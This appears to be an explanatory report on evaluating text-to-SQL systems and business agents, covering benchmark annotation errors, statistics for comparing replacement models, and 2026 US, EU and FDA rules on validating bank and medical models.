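Old queries are another source of information about how tables join. *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a system at Amazon that extracted 1,847 joins from past queries. On 209 BEAVER questions, where the researchers had to use schema documents instead of query logs, 95.7% of its queries ran without an error, compared with 60.8% for a system that only looked up table descriptions. A language model judge rated its queries better in 45.5% of cases and the simpler system's better in 34.0%. This advantage is much smaller because a query can run without an error and still answer the wrong question.

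### Wrong reference answers

All these scores depend on reference queries that people wrote or checked, and many of those are wrong. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) used an AI agent to check reference queries against the data. SQL experts then judged every problem it flagged and looked for similar ones. They found errors in 263 of 498 questions in BIRD's Mini-Dev set (52.8%) and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions with public reference queries (62.8%).

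In one case, the annotators had swapped latitude and longitude. In another, they had included kindergarten pupils in a count of grades 1 to 12. The researchers also counted ambiguous questions as errors, so the percentages don't refer only to incorrect SQL. Between a quarter and a third of the faulty examples had ambiguous questions.

To measure the effect on scores, Jin and Zhu took 100 random questions from BIRD's development set, corrected the 48 that had errors, and ran 16 systems on both versions.

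| System | Rank on original questions | Rank on corrected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

Correcting the annotators' mistakes in a sample of 100 questions raised CHESS's score from 62% to 81% and lowered SFT CodeS-15B's from 56% to 52%. On average, the corrections changed 16.4 of a system's answers from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong. Some answers had counted as right only because the system made the same mistake as the annotators. The system rankings before and after the corrections had a correlation of 0.32. With 100 questions, the order of systems with similar scores is partly chance, but the ranking on the uncorrected sample had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set.

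BIRD's maintainers released a revised development set in November 2025. *SALUS* (2026) found that they had changed 475 of the reference queries. For 109 of these, the question was the same but the new query gave a different result, and a manual check found that the old answer was wrong every time. Other teams have produced their own corrections, 412 in *MCI-SQL* (2026) and 259 in *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL* (2026). Researchers have been slow to switch to the revised set. *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026) includes runs from October 2026 that used the old version to keep the results comparable with earlier ones. A BIRD development score is therefore hard to interpret unless the version of the set is reported with it.

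The 94.2% on Spider 2.0-Snow is puzzling given the audit, because a system that answers correctly shouldn't match so many wrong references. Jin and Zhu used the reference queries from August 2025, and the maintainers updated them that October. The maintainers have also found that many tasks have several valid answers and have kept adjusting the scoring, according to *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026). These changes may have removed most of the errors, but systems tuned to the public answers may also have learned to reproduce mistakes. Only an audit of the current version could tell these explanations apart. BEAVER also needs an audit, because its annotators agreed on about 83% of cases when they reviewed the questions, so some of the failures could be faults in the test.

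### Agents in business software

Companies also want language models to update records, follow procedures and talk to customers. *CRMArena-Pro* (2025) tests agents on customer relationship software, which holds a company's sales and service records. The best agents completed about 58% of tasks when they received all the information at once, and about 35% when they had to obtain it through conversation. They were also poor at recognising confidential information. Telling the agents to protect it helped, but often made them worse at their tasks.

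A newer test, HANDBOOK.md, measures whether agents follow a long company policy while using business tools in five fields. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page lists late-2026 scores of 52.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 47.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 44.0% for Grok 4.7 and 36.6% for Gemini 4 Argon. Surge AI designed the test and reports the results itself. The tasks differ from CRMArena-Pro's, so the two sets of scores don't show whether agents improved between 2025 and 2026. The models may also rank differently at a particular company, as the endoscopy networks did at new clinics.

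Database queries are also harder to get right when they depend on a conversation. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo and colleagues, 2026) tests systems on tasks where they have to clear up unclear requests with the user. GPT-5 completed 8.67% of the tasks when the dialogue followed a fixed form and 17.00% when the model could choose its own steps.

### Building a company's own test

A company can start with a random sample of questions that staff have actually asked, so that common questions count for more than rare ones. Rare questions with serious consequences, such as those behind a regulatory report, should go in a separate set. The people who write the semantic layer should work with other questions and never see the test set. A sample of 400 questions usually gives an estimate within 4 or 5 percentage points of the system's true accuracy. That is enough to judge whether the system is usable, but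 not to compare minor improvements. *Beyond the Harness* (2026) compared two ways of supplying a model with past queries on 300 BEAVER questions and couldn't detect a difference.

Two analysts who know the data should write each reference query independently and settle any differences. *NL2SQLBench* (2026) recommends accepting several correct answers and marking ambiguous questions. The best response to an ambiguous question may be to ask what the user meant. The test data must also make wrong queries return different results from the right ones. Jin and Zhu had to change the database for six of their 100 examples because a wrong query could have returned the same result as the right one.

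The scoring rules of public tests may not suit a company. BIRD's official script compares rows as sets, ignoring their order, so a wrongly sorted list can pass. Spider 2.0-Lite ignores extra columns, according to *HybridResearcher* (2026), but at a company an extra column could expose confidential data such as salaries.

Rules for withholding doubtful answers also need testing on the company's own questions. Withholding empty results seemed sensible on BIRD, where only 6.5% of them were correct in one run and 3.2% in another. On Spider, however, *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* reports that 73.0% of empty results were correct, so the same rule would withhold mostly correct answers.

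Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so one run may be misleading. *LuthorSQL* (2026) compared Claude Opus, given candidate queries from a small model, with a cascade of the two models. The cascade scored higher in the first run (81.3% to 80.5%) but slightly lower over three runs (80.5% to 80.8%).

To test permissions, the company can run the same questions from accounts with different access rights and count leaks separately from ordinary errors. If 299 randomly chosen attempts produce no leak, it can be 95% confident that the leak rate is below 1%, by the same calculation used for the customer service answers. For payroll or medical data, even 1% would be far too high. The database itself should therefore enforce permissions, with each query running under the user's own account, so that a badly written query can't return forbidden rows.

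The results should include time and cost as well as accuracy. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* does this for 30 coding tasks. In November 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its highest setting solved 40% of them, with a confidence interval of 24% to 56%. A full run took about 71 hours and cost $1,575, or about $131 per solved task. A database question will probably cost far less, but staff may ask thousands a day. The results should also count the time analysts spend checking and correcting wrong answers.

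### When the supplier replaces the model

Suppliers regularly replace their models, and the company then has to check whether its system still works. It can run the old and new models on the same questions and count the gains (questions that only the new model gets right) and the losses (questions that only the old one gets right).

Suppose the old model answers 300 of 400 questions correctly and the new one 312. There are 42 gains and 30 losses, so accuracy rises by 3 points, from 75% to 78%. The other 328 questions, on which both models are right or both are wrong, can't show which is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the 72 that changed. If the models were equally good, each of these would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The test statistic is

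χ² = (gains − losses)² / (gains + losses) = 12² / 72 = 2,

which gives a p-value of about 0.16, too high to rule out chance. An exact version of the test, which is safer when few answers change, gives about 0.20.

The same 3-point rise could be much stronger evidence if the changes were more lopsided. With 15 gains and 3 losses, χ² is 144/18 = 8, and the p-value is about 0.005.

A p-value of 0.16 doesn't show that the models are equally good either, because the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 7. If the models kept disagreeing at the same rate, the company would need nearly 1,600 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point improvement. Few companies will check that many reference answers, so companies will often have to choose a model without being sure which is better.

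Reading the 30 losses may help more than collecting new questions. The switch is probably acceptable if most are rare questions with harmless errors, but it isn't if ten of them feed the monthly accounts, even if the average has risen. Some losses may be errors in the reference answers. Analysts should check the gains the same way, without knowing which model wrote each query, because correcting only the losses would favour the new model.

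Some of the 72 changes may be random. Running the old model twice shows how many answers change even when the model stays the same. If the company runs each model three times, it can use the majority result for each question. Treating the 1,200 answers from each model as separate questions would make the p-value too small, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

Replacing the model can also change behaviour that has little to do with SQL. Ruby on Rails (2026) describes a programming task worded like a report from a security test. Claude Fable 5 failed it in all three attempts, while its successor, Fable 5.1, fixed every problem in the report. The company should therefore repeat its permission tests and check which questions the new model refuses. If staff adjust the prompts for the new model, they need to do so using questions outside the test set.

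A model with the same name can behave differently on another provider's servers. *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* reran an open model through an outside provider that didn't disclose the numerical precision it used, and had to repair the spacing in every answer. A company can guard against such changes by recording the model version, provider and settings for each test, and rerunning a small set of questions on a schedule. Banks will have to design these checks largely themselves, since the 2026 US guidance on validating bank models excludes generative AI.

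## US guidance of 2026 on validating bank models

On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance on validating the statistical models that banks use in lending, pricing and risk control. Bankers call the old guidance SR 11-7 and the new guidance SR 26-2, after the numbers of the Federal Reserve's letters.

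The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines model risk as the potential for financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. Its definition of a model includes credit-scoring models but excludes spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. The OCC bulletin that announced the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

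Suppose a regional bank with $45 billion in assets wants to offer $10,000 home-repair loans for the first time. It buys a model that predicts default within two years. The vendor trained the model on personal loans from lenders across the country, so the bank would be applying it to a different population and product, and perhaps with a different definition of default.

| Part of validation | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
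|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Review the design and the evidence for the methods, data and assumptions | The same, but interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical than a review of theory |
| Outcomes analysis | Compare predictions with actual outcomes | The same, in a form that suits the model and the available data |
| Monitoring | Continue throughout use, and review each model at least once a year | Continue throughout use, at a frequency that depends on the model |
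| Independent challenge | People who neither built nor use the model should generally validate it | Reviewers need enough independence to be objective, but rigour matters more than organisational structure |
| Vendor models | Vendors should supply evidence about development and testing | The bank should develop an understanding of the model, even if it can't get the code, data or method |

*Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, describes the new approach as more explicitly based on risk and each institution's circumstances, with more emphasis on defining a model's purpose.

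### Evidence for a new product

The agencies advise a bank to consider additional analysis when it uses a model beyond its original purpose. For the repair loans, the bank would want the vendor to tell it:

- which lenders, regions, years and types of loan the training data came from
- how the vendor defined default, and what it did about applicants whom the lenders had refused
- how well the model ranked borrowers, and how accurate its probabilities were, in the bank's region and for loans of a similar size and purpose
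- how a lender must measure each input
- when the vendor last changed the model.

A national AUROC would be weak evidence by itself, because applicants across the country probably vary more than those in one region. It may also depend on the vendor's own definition of the outcome, as Epic's did for sepsis.

The bank could test the model itself by having the vendor score old applications for its ordinary personal loans, using only facts known at the time, and comparing the scores with how the loans turned out. This would test the model on borrowers in the bank's region, but not on the new product. For banks with few defaults of their own, Moody's recommends in *From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2* using a proxy portfolio, a set of loans chosen to resemble the bank's. Repair loans from other lenders would cover the new product, but probably come from other regions. Even if the model did well on both tests,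 the bank would have no direct evidence about repair loans in its own region until it had made some.

The agencies accept that a bank may sometimes have to use a model before it finishes validating it, and they suggest limiting its use in the meantime. A cap on the number of repair loans would limit the bank's losses, but also what the bank learns. Suppose the model predicts that 3% of borrowers will default. Among 300 loans, the bank would expect 9 defaults, and chance alone could produce anything from about 4 to 15. If the true risk were 4.5%, about 13 or 14 borrowers would default, and the bank usually couldn't tell that the model was wrong. With 2,000 loans, the bank would expect 60 defaults, with a range of about 45 to 75, and a true risk of 4.5% would produce about 90. If the bank lost 60% of each defaulted loan, the extra 30 defaults would cost it $180,000. These ranges assume that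 borrowers default independently, so a local recession would widen them.

The defaults also take two years to appear, so in the meantime the bank, like the streaming service with its churn model, has to rely on indirect signs such as missed payments in the first six months. The 2011 guidance asked for a review at least once a year. In 2025 the OCC clarified that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models annually. RiskTemplate, a compliance website, expects in *Regulatory Compliance* (2026) that annual validation will remain the right choice for most credit underwriting models, and suggests a three-year cycle, or reviews after specified events, for less important ones. Even a yearly check seems too slow for a new product.

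If more borrowers default than the model predicted, the agencies suggest considering an overlay (an adjustment to the model's output), recalibration or redevelopment. Like an intercept correction, an overlay that raises everyone's predicted risk won't help if only some kinds of borrower are riskier than the model estimates.

The bank also needs someone who can stop the launch. The agencies call this "effective challenge", a term they kept from the 2011 guidance, and say that challengers need expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. The manager who proposed the repair loans would be a poor choice, and so would the vendor. The vendor's own validation report can inform the review but not replace it. The bank may hire outsiders to do the work, as long as it oversees them.

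### When the vendor withholds details

RiskTemplate reports that under the 2011 guidance, vendors often refused to share evidence about how they had developed their models, and most banks tested the models' performance instead. RiskTemplate thinks the new guidance formally accepts this substitute. RiskTemplate gives no figures for how often vendors refused.

The law firm's summary in Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) says that the principles still apply where banks are "unable to validate" a vendor's model. This could give banks the wrong impression. The agencies write only that a bank may not receive the code, data or method, and they still call the validation of vendor products important. A bank without the code can test the model's behaviour:

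1. Send the model invented applications that differ in one respect, such as existing debt, and see how the score changes. If more debt lowers the predicted risk, the vendor should explain why.
2. Fit a simple model to the bank's own personal loans, run both models on the same applicants, and have loan officers read the files on which they disagree most.
3. Compare past scores with outcomes separately for groups such as self-employed borrowers.

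These tests reveal faults only in the kinds of cases the bank tries. They might miss a shortcut that works for personal loans but fails for repair loans. The bank could more easily suspect such a fault if it knew what was in the training data.

The bank has the most influence over the vendor before it signs the contract. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* suggests terms for AI suppliers that would also suit a credit model, including notice of material changes, audit rights and an allocation of liability. The bank could add a right to keep the old version for a few months after each update, so it can run both versions on the same applications. Otherwise its default records may apply to a version it no longer uses.

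The agencies have also proposed new guidance on suppliers of all kinds, with comments due by 16 November 2026. According to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*, it would let a bank accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical or alternatives are limited. That might cover a payment network with no competitors. The case for accepting a credit model whose vendor discloses little would be weaker if other vendors share more evidence, and the bank can also decide not to offer the loans.

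### Flexibility or weaker discipline

The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say that non-compliance won't lead to supervisory criticism. A footnote adds that they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices resulting from poor management of model risk. The letter to banks in FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) makes the same reservation by stating that non-compliance "alone" won't bring criticism. An examiner therefore can't criticise the regional bank merely for skipping a review described in the guidance. The examiner would have to show that the bank's lending had become unsafe, which may be hard before the losses appear.

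The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas Management Solutions (2026) finds no such threshold in the 2011 guidance. A $20 billion bank that bought the same model for the same loans would generally fall outside the new guidance, unless it had significant exposure to model risk. The model would be no less likely to fail there, and the smaller bank would probably take longer to see enough defaults to notice the failure. State examiners may still question such a bank. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI.

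The agencies defend the flexibility on the grounds that the same model can pose different risks at different banks. If a bank no longer has to review every minor model each year, its validators can spend more time on a model used to decide thousands of loans. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need to check that AI systems operate safely (Harker, 2026, *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*).

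Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has urged the agencies to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that she warned these policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks. She was objecting to limits on examiners in general, and the article doesn't mention the model guidance, but her objection applies to the guidance too. Validation costs money and delays a launch, and the losses it guards against might never happen, so the people who want to launch have an incentive to cut it short. A validator who could once cite the examiners' expectations now has to persuade them without that support.

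The change has probably weakened banks' bargaining power with model vendors. A vendor may ignore one regional bank's request for evidence, but it would find it harder to ignore the same request from every customer, made because regulators expect it. If RiskTemplate is right that vendors often refused anyway, the loss is small. Comparing how many models banks validated, restricted or rejected before and after April 2026 would show whether banks have become less strict about validation.

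### Generative AI and the promised request for information

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI (systems that produce content or take actions) from the guidance because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". As a result, the guidance can cover only part of a product. If the vendor's software used a language model to estimate income from bank statements and boosted trees to predict default, the guidance would cover the trees but not the language model, even though a wrong income estimate would produce a wrong score. The agencies leave controls for the excluded part to the bank's own risk management. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) argues that banks are still obliged to deal with these risks.

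In April, the OCC said the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". Such a request collects comments and creates no rules. In June, the consultancy Protiviti (2026) still described it as forthcoming. Searches up to early December 2026 did not find it. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC has published a separate request, which mentions agentic AI, about its examinations of banks' information technology.

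Meanwhile, examiners were asking banks in June to map their use of AI in lending and other higher-risk areas, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October they were also asking how banks limit, audit and shut down AI agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

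On 4 November, OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", the US government's new name for AI. It mainly concerns the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. Like that guidance, it isn't enforceable. The OCC suggests classifying a system by the consequences of its actions, the authority it has and the degree of human oversight. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may then pose more risk than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The April guidance, by contrast, excludes most rule-based software from its definition of a model, whatever the software's consequences. According to the law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC also recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if it changes through updates, prompts or a supplier's modifications.

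### Binding duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, places legal duties on developers of "high-risk" systems, which include models that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual and behavioural setting in which people will use the system, as far as the system's purpose requires. If the regional bank were in Europe, its vendor would find it harder to rely only on data from national personal loans when selling a model for repair loans.

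Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and developers must declare its accuracy in the instructions for use. A European bank would therefore get some of the information that a US vendor can withhold. But the Act sets no minimum accuracy and no test for "sufficiently representative", so a developer could comply and still have too few local cases to detect a failure.

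These duties don't yet apply. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review gives both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

*Update Opacity* (2026) explains that the Act requires developers to repeat the conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a change to the system's intended purpose, such as a new target population. Moving from personal loans to repair loans might count, depending on how the vendor had described the purpose. For credit scoring, however, developers carry out this assessment themselves. The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers can specify future changes in the original assessment and then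 make them without repeating it.

### Medical updates approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test and introduce each one. According to the Greek news site Newsbeast, if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. A plan for a sepsis alarm could, for example, allow retraining on each hospital's records, as long as every retrained version passed specified tests. This would partly solve the problem that local retraining creates a separate model at every hospital.

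The FDA asks for test data kept separate from development and a justified reference standard (the source of the correct answers), according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026). *Beyond P-Values* (2026) criticises the FDA's guidance for not specifying how manufacturers should quantify safety and effectiveness over time. A plan can therefore be no stricter than the limits the manufacturer proposes and the FDA accepts.

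Researchers at the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden proposed a procedure for such decisions, called AEGIS, in a paper published in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 October 2026. According to Newsbeast, AEGIS combines retraining on new data, performance monitoring and rules the manufacturer sets beforehand. It gives each new version of a model one of four results: approval, conditional approval, referral for clinical review or rejection. A separate alarm indicates whether the version already in use needs investigation.

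Keeping the alarm separate is useful because rejecting an update doesn't make the old version safe. Suppose a hospital's sepsis model used to catch 80% of cases but now catches 65%, below its limit of 75%, and a retrained version catches 70%. A manufacturer that only compared the two versions would install the new one. A manufacturer with a fixed limit and a separate alarm would reject the new version and also investigate the old one, and it might have to restrict the old model's use until a version met the limit.

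AEGIS was tested on a model that detects sepsis in past intensive care records and on another that outlines brain tumours in MRI scans. Between them, the tests produced all four results, so AEGIS's rules can distinguish between different situations. However, past records can't show whether patients would be safer if manufacturers followed those rules. AEGIS only supports decisions, and the manufacturer remains responsible for them under the existing rules.

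A bank doesn't need a regulator's permission to update a credit model, but it could use the same method. Before it starts making the repair loans, it could write down how many defaults would lead it to recalibrate the model, stop lending or replace the vendor. Setting these limits early would make it harder for the managers responsible to explain away bad results.

### What compliance records can't show

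A bank could have all the records these arrangements produce and still not know whether its model works. Its file on the repair loans might contain an inventory entry, a signed validation report and monitoring reports completed on schedule, but the only accuracy figure might come from the vendor's national test.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about self-driving cars. Companies that tested them in California had to report their mileage and each time the automated system stopped driving the car, called a disengagement. The state's motor vehicle department never intended the reports for comparing companies, which chose different roads and conditions for their tests. Federal crash reports have a similar problem because they don't include the distance driven, so a company with more cars on the road tends to report more crashes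 even if its cars are safer.

Lin and colleagues describe four ways such data can fail to support a claim about performance. The recorded event may not measure the ability in question, the number of opportunities for the event may be unknown, the conditions may differ from those in the claim, or the collection method may have shaped the result. They draw their evidence from one field and offer no new measurements, but the same faults are easy to find in banking.

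Suppose two banks use the same vendor's model. Bank A reports 90 defaults on 3,000 loans, a rate of 3%, and Bank B reports 60 defaults on 1,000 loans, a rate of 6%. Bank B has the higher default rate, but if the model predicted 2% at Bank A and 6% at Bank B, its average prediction was right at Bank B and a third too low at Bank A. Even when the default counts are accurate, finding this error also requires the number of loans and the model's predictions.

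Even complete records of loans and defaults leave out the applicants whom the bank refused. If the model wrongly rejects self-employed people who would have repaid, the monitoring reports will look the same as if it had been right to reject them. The bank could check for such errors by approving a small random sample of applicants just below its cut-off and tracking their repayments. Some of those loans would lose money, and the 2026 guidance does not specifically call for this test.
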